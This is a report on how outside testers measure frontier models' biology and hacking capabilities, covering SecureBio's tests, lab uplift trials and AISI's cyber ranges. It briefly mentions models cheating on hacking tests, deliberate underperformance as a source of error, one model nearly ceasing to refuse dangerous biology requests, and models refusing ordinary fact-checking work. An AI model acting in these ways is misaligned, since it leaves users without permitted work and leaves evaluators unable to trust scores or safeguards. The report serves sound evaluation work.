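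SecureBio's other agent test of GPT-6.2 Astra covers a high-risk task. The railfree version scored 69.8%, slightly below the railfree GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. A high score doesn't always mean that a method would work in practice. GPT-6 Astra had produced the first response to earn full marks on both of the test's criteria, but SecureBio's experts had doubts about the method's efficiency and reliability, and couldn't say whether it was feasible.

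The most important finding about GPT-6.2 Astra came from the same test. With classifiers turned off, its first version refused only 2.1% of requests, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. In some of the other cases, it replaced the dangerous part of the request with something harmless and kept helping. SecureBio thought the substitution might reduce the direct risk, but the help could still carry over to a dangerous case.

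SecureBio reported the problem to OpenAI, and the updated version refused 100% of the requests. Classifiers had blocked all of the requests to the three versions with full safeguards throughout, so an ordinary customer would have got nothing from the faulty version either. Trained refusals still matter because an attacker might get past the classifiers, and because OpenAI can turn the classifiers off for trusted users.

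Outside testing before release was useful here because SecureBio found a fault that the finished product would have hidden, and OpenAI changed the model in time. The perfect score on the retest is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI knew which test the model had failed, and that test doesn't measure how the updated version would respond to other dangerous requests.

A model could also pass any test of refusals by refusing everything, so SecureBio's safeguard prompts include harmless questions. Too much caution can also hinder legitimate work. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes trying to have AI agents fact-check his own review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model he tried refused at some point because of the subject, so he did the checking himself.

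GPT-6 Astra far outscores virologists on VCT, but it fell short of the standards OpenAI chose for its own computer tasks, which ask the model to predict experimental results. OpenAI uses these tasks to test for its Critical threshold. In one, which the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics developed, the model sees 5,000 measurements and predicts 1,100 others. GPT-6 Astra's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the true results, where 1 would mean exactly the right order. A simple method using a freely available biology model gets 0.288, and OpenAI's provisional threshold is 0.600. GPT-6 Astra also missed the thresholds on the three other tasks.

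### Questioning by biologists

Scientists can also question a model themselves and follow up on anything that looks interesting or worrying. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio's virologists examined the model's knowledge of dual-use topics and how readily it answered high-risk questions.

For SecureBio's earlier report on GPT-5.6 Sol, its specialists in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics talked with the railfree version. They found its answers concise and well thought out, and judged that it meaningfully helped even experts on dual-use tasks. A person still had to guide it because its judgement and sense of perspective were limited. Without OpenAI's classifiers, it sometimes included potentially hazardous information in its answers.

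Most of this would be hard to learn from a question set. A score doesn't show that a model has good knowledge but poor judgement, or that it gives dangerous details nobody asked for. An expert can also notice that an answer with full marks would fail in a laboratory, as SecureBio's reviewers suspected of GPT-6 Astra's best response on the high-risk test.

However, the findings depend on which expert questions the model. Two virologists might have different conversations with it and form different opinions, and neither opinion is easy to compare with last year's. Experts may also get more out of the model than a beginner would, because they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. Their impressions are good evidence of how much the model helps experts, but much weaker evidence of how much it helps novices, the group that OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower thresholds concern.

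### Trials with people

The most direct way to test whether a model helps people is to give it to some of them and not to others. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do with the model than with the other resources they already have. The comparison group normally has internet access, since an attacker without AI could still use a search engine.

#### A trial on computers

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. Some participants could use several leading models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

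Accuracy was over 17% in the AI group, compared with about 5% in the group without AI. Zhang and colleagues put the improvement at 4.16 times, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that looks like a ratio of odds, and the plain ratio of the two accuracy figures is nearer 3.4. Novices with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The experts had at most half an hour per question, which may make the novices look better than they were.

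The models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them. The novices were apparently ignoring good answers, asking poor questions or trusting the wrong model. A tester who looks only at a model's own score could therefore overestimate how much it would help a novice.

The study's design had weaknesses that the headline figure doesn't reflect. Only the 47 participants with a science or engineering background were randomly assigned to a group, and each of them typically did a single task. The other ten alternated between working with and without AI. All participants knew whether they were working with AI, which could have affected how hard they tried. Still, the effect was large, and even the bottom of the interval is well above no effect. The result is good evidence that AI helps novices answer difficult biology questions, but not that it helps them do laboratory work.

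#### A trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. The researchers worked mainly at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. Earlier hands-on studies had been very short or had at most ten participants.

Hong and colleagues randomly gave 77 of 153 participants access to AI and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that served as a harmless stand-in for producing a virus. They had goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond safety training.

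The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to groups. The judges didn't know which group a sample came from. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

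| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks completed | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture task, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Cell culture task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all the data | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

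AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome, but so few people finished the core tasks that the trial was unlikely to detect one. The interval of 0.24 to 2.62 is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

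The other results show signs of a modest benefit. Participants with AI did better at cell culture (keeping living cells healthy and growing) and succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks, but these are not 22 independent pieces of evidence, because someone who gets further at one step is more likely to be ahead at the next. The estimate of 1.42 for a typical task comes from an analysis that Hong and colleagues designed after seeing how few people had finished. It suggests that AI probably helped a little and is unlikely to have made success more than about 2.6 times as likely.

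The laboratory trial and the computer trial used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. With the models' help, novices did several times better on written problems. In the laboratory, the best estimate was an improvement of about 40%, but the results were also consistent with no improvement. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable because the participants and tasks were different, but the gap suggests that much of the help novices got on written problems didn't carry over to experiments.

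#### Why the models didn't help more

One possible reason is that laboratory work depends on skills, such as handling cells, that are hard to learn from text and may be easier to learn by watching someone. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

Participants may also have used the models badly. For example, four in ten of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. But heavier users were not clearly more successful at cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped.

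The models' advice was a problem too. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations for SecureBio and RAND, a research institute. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models had often given incorrect advice, including the wrong choice of materials. The models from 2026 that they tested gave more accurate advice.

This last explanation affects how long the trial's result remains reassuring. People learn hand skills slowly however much AI improves, but newer models may already have stopped giving the bad advice that mid-2025 models gave. Better advice wouldn't necessarily lead to more successful experiments, because a beginner still has to understand it and carry it out. Finding out whether it does would take another trial with current models.

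Trials are needed because even expert predictions can be wrong. Before seeing the results, experts in the field and forecasters with strong records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Both predictions were too high, especially the one for the AI group.

### What the scores say about risk

Ho and Berg argue that the biology tests labs were using in 2025 did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon. Their main reason is that the tests leave out much of the difficulty. An attacker would need hands-on skill, which multiple-choice questions can't measure. They would also have to get a laboratory and supplies without attracting attention, and then work through trial and error. Turner, who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, spends most of his review on the same gap between what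 these tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

Many labs also publish too little for outsiders to judge their tests. Ho and Berg give the example of Anthropic's trial of whether Claude Opus 4 could help people plan to acquire a biological weapon. People using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's system card gave a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant risk. That would be a score of 125%, but the card didn't explain whether scores could go above 100%. It is reasonable to keep dangerous details secret, but publishing the range of possible scores would hardly reveal any.

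There are good replies to the argument about hands-on skill. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio to argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so society shouldn't count on inexperience to protect it. The Active Site trial gives each side some support. More than half of the novices without AI managed the cell culture task, which the researchers had expected to be difficult, but hardly anyone completed all three core tasks. Ho and Berg themselves suspect that sceptics overstate the importance of hands-on skill, and they add that quite a lot of people already have access to a suitable laboratory.

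Automation could weaken the barrier further. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments on DNA. Someone who uses such a laboratory needs less practical skill. But people still had to build and stock AutoDNA and fix some of its failures, and its designers didn't measure how much it would help a novice.

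Question sets are more useful for ruling risk out than for proving it, which is the best argument for using them. A model that can't answer basic questions about virology is unlikely to be much help to an attacker, so a low score is reassuring. Ho and Berg acknowledge that a high score is harder to interpret, because the model may know a great deal and still be of little practical use. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to strengthen its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, since the tests could no longer rule out serious help to amateurs. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High in biology on similar grounds. It calls this a precaution and accepts that laboratory trials may eventually lead it to change the classification.

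This defence no longer applies to the leading models, which overtook the experts on VCT in early 2025. By then, OpenAI's o3 was already outperforming 94% of virologists in their own specialities, according to an essay by one of the Active Site researchers (METR, 2026). A high VCT score can't rule anything out for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra. The test is still useful for this purpose with smaller models, or with models whose weights anyone can download.

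For the leading models, question sets are now mainly useful for showing change. If a new model scores about the same as its predecessor across several sets, the developer has some reason to think the existing safeguards are still suitable. A sudden jump is a reason to look more closely before release. SecureBio used its results on GPT-6.2 Astra in roughly this way when it described mixed changes and no distinct step up. However, a model can become more useful to a beginner by explaining things better while its score stays the same.

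Translating any of these results into an actual level of danger currently relies on opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports one attempt. Forecasters judged that if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The Active Site trial makes an effect that large unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models. After the forecasters saw its results and each other's estimates, their views of the risk moved much closer together. This agreement shows that a trial can settle some arguments, though the forecasters could all be wrong in the same direction.

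Laboratory trials can mislead too. They may overestimate the danger if the tasks are too easy or the researchers provide things an attacker would struggle to get. The Active Site participants, for instance, had a working laboratory and a stock of materials. Trials may underestimate the danger because a determined attacker could work for much longer than eight weeks and would care more about the result than a student paid by the hour.

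These trials are also slow. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. SecureBio had 18 days to assess GPT-6.2 Astra, so it could not have completed a trial like Active Site's before release. Ho and Berg suggested running such trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for every new model.

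## How outsiders test hacking capability

Outsiders mainly test hacking ability by setting the model short challenges with a hidden answer, placing it in a cyber range (a simulated computer network), or letting it attack real software in a closed laboratory. The model usually works alone as an agent inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Hacking tests mostly measure how far a model gets without human help, unlike biology tests, which mostly measure what it knows or how much it could help a person.

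AISI's standard practice in these capability evaluations was to turn off the developers' hacking classifiers and allow internet access.

### Short challenges with a hidden answer

In a "capture the flag" challenge, the model has to break into a deliberately weak system and return a hidden string, as in ExploitGym. A correct string doesn't prove that the model solved the problem as intended, since UK AISI has found cheating in all of its hacking tests.

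AISI has about 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the lowest level suits someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. The next three correspond roughly to one to three, three to ten, and more than ten years of experience in the field. The hardest level has the fewest tasks, only 8 of the 70 that AISI uses for comparisons over time.

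No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did about as well, averaging 71.4% on AISI's advanced set of expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder noted that the gap was within the margin of error and that every leading model had solved all the basic tasks since at least February 2026.

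AISI also compares models with people by time. It timed experts on just over a third of its short tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It can then work out a model's time horizon, which here means the length of task, in expert time, that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes when AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. (A token is a short piece of text, and testers use the number of tokens a model reads and writes as a measure of effort.)

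In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains why the margin can't be measured. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. When a model does that, its results would be the same whether its horizon was 12 hours or 12 days.

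Commercial testers have the same problem. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*) that his company had judged public benchmarks "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. Armadin sells AI-driven attacks that test its clients' systems, so he has a reason to criticise other tests, but AISI's results support his claim.

The tasks are also too narrow. Each one tests a single skill, while a real intrusion can involve dozens of connected steps over days or weeks. A model could be excellent at every skill and still lose track partway through an intrusion.

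### Cyber ranges

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine those skills. Experts build a network of simulated machines and give the model a goal, such as taking control of a particular part of the network. The model has to explore, plan, and recover when something fails. It succeeds if it reaches the goal, but on ranges with a known route, testers also count the steps completed so they can compare models that never finish.

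AISI's most widely used range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small company. It has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete it. That figure was not timed, so it gives only a rough idea of how a model compares with a person.

The result can depend on how long the tester lets the model work. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an academic benchmark, limits each task to two hours, and to 150 actions for attacks on websites or 500 for longer attacks inside a network. Fixed limits make comparisons fair and keep costs down. But the fastest successful run on AISI's hardest range took more than five hours, so every model would have scored zero there under a two-hour limit.

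Step counts can mislead as well. A model may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't keep track of a long plan, and testers can't tell which from the count alone. Mythos Preview at first failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure was almost no evidence of how it would handle the industrial part.

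### Real software in a closed laboratory

Short challenges and most ranges contain deliberately planted weaknesses. In tests on real software, the tester installs a current product in an isolated environment without adding any flaws. The tester then sets a goal that a program can verify, such as running a command the model shouldn't be able to run. The model succeeds if it reaches the goal, whether by finding a zero-day or by exploiting a known flaw in a realistic setup.

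This is the closest of the three to what worries people about AI and hacking. A model that finds a new flaw can't have memorised the answer, and attackers could use that flaw against the same product outside the laboratory.

However, a failure to hack a real product is harder to interpret than a failure on a capture-the-flag challenge, which always has a solution. A well-made product might have no flaw that would achieve the goal, and then even the best hacker would fail. Nobody knows the highest achievable score on such a test, so a score of 38% can't be read like 38% on an exam.

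In an easier version, the model gets a real flaw that is already public and has to build a working exploit for it. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, does this with 41 flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. It gives partial credit for reaching milestones, which makes its scores easy to misread, as the Kimi K3 test below shows.

### Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra

Irregular used all three kinds of test when it assessed GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. Its Atomic Challenges are short, well-defined tasks. CyScenarioBench contains longer, multi-stage attacks, and FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware. Irregular gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same tests for comparison.

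| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | None solved | None solved |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
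| Atomic, evading detection | 51% | 52% |

The short challenges alone showed only a small improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already near the top in two of the three categories. On real software, where there was plenty of room to improve, GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The difficulty labels are less reliable than the totals. Irregular assigned them by predicting how hard each challenge would be, but evidently what is hard for a model isn't quite what Irregular expected. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The two models can still be compared because they attempted the same challenges, but a claim like "the model has now reached Hard" is rather weak.

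Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges, which suggests a limit to their abilities. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Most of the Medium and Hard challenges also went unsolved.

I would not want to pass over the last row of the table, where almost nothing changed.

GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at breaking in but no better at avoiding detection. That matters for every other result in this section, because hardly any of the tests include a defender trying to detect the model.

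GPT-6 Astra also found several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some in widely used software and mobile devices. Irregular is reporting them to the makers and has described them only in general terms. In one case, the test setup had turned off a layer of protection that users normally have, so the flaw would not be enough for a complete attack by itself. The model still found a new flaw and built an exploit for it, which is difficult.

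### AISI's ranges in 2026

AISI's ranges show how quickly the leading models improved during the year. The table gives the number of runs in which each model completed the whole attack.

| Reported | Model | Range | Complete runs | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Planted route, no defenders or security tools |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Same |
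| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Same |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | Small, undefended network |
| July | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | Planted route, no defenders or security tools |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | No planted route, automated protection but no security team |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | Same |
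| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | Same |

#### The Last Ones

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, reaching the end in three of its ten runs. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten, so the other seven runs must have stopped at about step 18 on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

The range is easier to attack than a real company's network because the model starts with access and the designers left a route for it to find. Nobody monitors the range, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, and said it couldn't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

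GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish. AISI first reported two complete runs out of ten and gave the figure as three in May.

By then AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs, up from three. This is weak evidence of improvement, because with so few runs, two versions with the same true success rate would show a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The newer version's three completions of Cooling Tower are stronger evidence, because no model had finished that range before. AISI noted that a model can become noticeably more capable between releases, so results for one version may not hold for the next.

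#### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to make its weights downloadable by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their joint findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The test came too late to influence the original release, but it gave defenders some idea of the model's hacking ability before anyone could download it and remove its safeguards.

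Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack the simulated network. The institutes tested the American models with safeguards turned off, so refusals don't explain why Kimi K3 did worse.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, about halfway through the range. The best American models averaged 28.5, and GLM-5.2, which had been the best downloadable model at hacking in June, averaged 11. Kimi K3 also completed the range in one of ten attempts, which would matter more to an attacker than its average.

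ExploitBench gives credit for intermediate milestones, so its scores don't measure how often a model builds a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but all of Kimi K3's credit came from these milestones. It never achieved full control in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

UK AISI and CAISI called their assessment of Kimi K3 preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. The assessment is good evidence that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at building exploits, but weaker evidence about its hacking ability in general.

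The test also shows that governments can measure a foreign model's hacking ability soon after release and warn people about it. But a voluntary agreement with an American company gives them no say over a Chinese model.

#### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, and expected it to remain difficult for some time. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has no planted route, unlike The Last Ones. AISI gave the model only its objective, which was to take control of the research part of the network.

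GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and a technical fault unrelated to the model ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed below its Critical threshold, failed every time. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical.

How the models worked impressed AISI as much as the result. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

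Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main ones:

- The models' hacking safeguards were off.
- Automated protection was running, but no person or AI system responded to alarms.
- Some of the usual Windows protections were off because they didn't work well on simulated machines.
- The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
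- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

A mistake in the setup of AISI's test also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. They had no passwords, but they were in a similar position to an attacker who already had a foothold. This considerably weakens the result as evidence that a model can enter a hardened network from the internet, but weakens it much less as evidence of what a model can do once inside. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

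Other conditions made the test harder. The models had no internet access, according to Thesis9, although a real attacker would have it. AISI also thinks a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could improve these results. A small network is easier for an attacker to navigate, but it also has fewer possible ways in.

The results in Zero Energy are compatible with Irregular's conclusion about fully hardened targets, even though GPT-6 Astra compromised a hardened network in every run it completed. Irregular tested individual products, whereas a network gives an attacker many products to target, along with the connections between them. AISI's models also had the accidental head start and plenty of time, with GPT-6 Astra typically taking almost two days. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, so a claim that a model can or can't defeat hardened targets is of little use without a description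 of the target.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again, so the success rate of a single attempt can understate the risk. If each try succeeds with chance p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k tries fail. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has a 49% chance of at least one success in three tries, and an 89% chance in ten. At 10% per try, roughly Kimi K3's success rate on The Last Ones, the chance over ten tries is 65%.

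The same performance can look very different depending on how testers count successes. *AgentCyberRange* counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in three tries, so a model with a 20% success rate would score about 49%. AISI usually reports how many of ten runs succeeded, so the same model would score about two out of ten.

By the same formula, a model that succeeds 20% of the time will fail ten times in a row in about 11% of cases, so ten straight failures don't prove that a model can't do a task. Long runs of successes are more informative. A model with an 80% success rate would complete all 12 runs only about 7% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on Zero Energy is probably above 80%.

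Assuming that every try is independent and has the same chance of success can overstate how much extra tries help. A model that always solves the same one of five tasks and never solves the other four averages 20%, but extra tries don't improve its results. Real results lie between these two cases. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. If it had a 59% chance at every scenario, it would solve any given one within five tries about 99% of the time. The scenario it never solved probably required something it couldn't do, and more tries might not have helped.

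In a real attack, a failed attempt may also alert the defenders, who can then close the way in, so the formula overstates the risk to a company with a good security team. But a criminal who doesn't care which company they break into can try ten companies once each and, with a 20% success rate, would expect to break into two.

### Cost per success

Repeated attempts cost money, so testers also look at cost per success. If every try costs the same, the average cost of a success is the cost of one try divided by the chance that it works. At $100 per try and a 20% success rate, a success costs $500 on average.

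Failed runs often cost more than successful ones because the model keeps going until its budget runs out. If a failure costs $100 and a success $50, a model with a 20% success rate fails four times for each success, so the total cost per success is $450. Reporting only the cost of successful runs would put the figure at $50.

This problem doesn't arise on Zero Energy for the two Astra models, since every completed run succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The figures in most headlines, 5 hours 18 minutes and $50, are from GPT-6.2 Astra's single best run. Some coverage also compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the network, which is a different task from breaking into it.

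The cost of a run depends heavily on the model. AISI estimated that a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. But DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far on The Last Ones as the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, and cost per success can't be calculated for a model that never reaches the goal, however cheap its runs are.

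Irregular gave no cost figures, but reported that successful FrontierCyber runs were substantially cheaper with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at the same price per token. A model could solve more challenges just because more was spent on each, but that apparently wasn't the case with GPT-6 Astra.

Cost per success is most useful for comparing a model with a person. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, or $2,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. At $85 per run, a model that succeeded only once in 20 tries would still be cheaper, at an average of $1,700 per success. An attacker might prefer an unreliable model to a reliable expert if failed attempts don't get them caught. However, the $85 covers only the use of the model, not the skill and equipment someone would need to set it up and point it at a target.

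### Biology and hacking tests compared

Hacking tests are generally better at showing that a model can do the dangerous thing itself, because biology tests rely on harmless substitutes. Hacking tests are also quick to run. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released the model. The Active Site laboratory trial, by comparison, took months.

Evidence of how much models help people is better in biology than in hacking, thanks to uplift trials. AISI's work on Zero Energy did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A model that can't complete an attack alone might still be very useful to someone who takes over when it gets stuck, and a test of the model alone would miss this.

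The two fields also differ in how long their results have to stay secret. Publishing the details of a software flaw does much less harm once the software's maker has fixed it. Nobody can fix a biological weakness that way, so a dangerous answer in biology may have to stay secret indefinitely.

| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Main outside testers | SecureBio; research groups such as Active Site for human trials | Irregular, UK AISI, CAISI |
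| Typical task | Answer expert questions, rebuild biological software, help novices in a laboratory | Find a hidden string, take over a simulated network, break into real software |
| Proof of success | Marked answers, expert judgement, or completed harmless laboratory tasks | A correct string, control of the target, or a working exploit |
| Human baseline | Experts' scores on the same questions; in trials, novices with only the internet | Time an expert would need, partly measured and partly estimated |
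| Cost | Low for question sets; high for trials, which need a laboratory and many participants | From about $1 to $85 for a full-length run on The Last Ones; a median of $168 or $429 per success on Zero Energy |
| Speed | Days for question sets; months for trials | Hours or days per run, but months to build a new range |
| What testers can publish | Scores and general findings; dangerous details may stay secret indefinitely | Scores and general findings at once; details of a flaw after its maker has fixed it |

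## What can make the scores wrong

A model can score too high or too low for its ability, for example because it found the answers online or because the tester stopped it too early. The table lists the main sources of error apart from refusals, which lower scores mostly in biology.

| Source of error | Usual effect on the score | Where it causes more trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Too low | Hacking |
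| Small computing budget | Too low | Hacking |
| Questions seen in training | Too high | Both, but harder to fix in biology |
| Shortcuts | Too high if the tester misses them | Hacking |
| Faulty tasks | Too high or too low | More common in hacking, harder to notice in biology |
| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | Probably biology question sets |
| Saturated tests | Too low for the strongest models | Both, but harder to fix in biology |

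### OpenAI's guidance for outside testers

OpenAI published its playbook for third-party evaluations on 29 May 2026. It asks testers to state which of three kinds of claim their test supports, because each kind needs a different setup:

- A capability claim is that a model can do a certain kind of task. The tester should give the model the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have.
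- A safeguard claim is that a model's protections can withstand a certain kind of attacker. The tester should attack them as strongly as that attacker could.
- A comparison claim is that one model does better than another. The tester should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one harness or a fixed set of them.

A result that supports one claim can mislead people who use it for another. For example, a basic harness may rank two models fairly while understating what both can do. In safeguard tests, weak attacks make the protections look better than they are, while a budget that no real attacker would have can exaggerate the danger.

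OpenAI also wants testers to describe their harness and budget, and to say how they checked for shortcuts, refusals, contamination, faulty tasks and deliberate underperformance. Contamination means the model saw the questions or answers in training, or could look them up during the test.

Most of this advice is sound. Much of it would raise the capability scores of OpenAI's own models, which a company that cared only about looking safe would not want. OpenAI's suggestion that its coding tool, Codex, could serve as a shared harness for comparisons needs more caution, because rivals' models might not perform at their best in it. The guidance also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment.

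### Weak elicitation

Weak elicitation makes a score too low because the model could have done better with a different setup. This affects hacking tests more, since a long attack depends on the harness at every step. For example, a long task can produce more text than a model can take in at once, so some harnesses use "compaction", which condenses the earlier work and keeps the parts that matter. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges with compaction, so a tester who left it out would have underestimated the model.

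METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation tries to avoid the problem. METR first runs a new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set. Keeping the sets separate matters because a harness tuned on the test tasks could make the model look better than it is.

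A multiple-choice question about virology leaves less room for this kind of error, because the model only has to give one answer. But biology tests that run the model as an agent, such as SecureBio's ReproBAIT, depend on the harness much as hacking tests do.

No tester can try every setup, so OpenAI describes its capability results for GPT-6 Astra as a lower bound. It says that more training, longer runs or a different harness could bring out abilities that neither it nor its outside testers saw.

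### Small computing budgets

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model can use on a task, and a model that reaches the limit fails. When AISI raised the limit on its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so even the higher scores understate what the models could do.

The same thing happens on shorter tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, which means that each doubling added about the same number of percentage points:

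success rate at budget B = success rate at budget A + g × log₂(B ÷ A)

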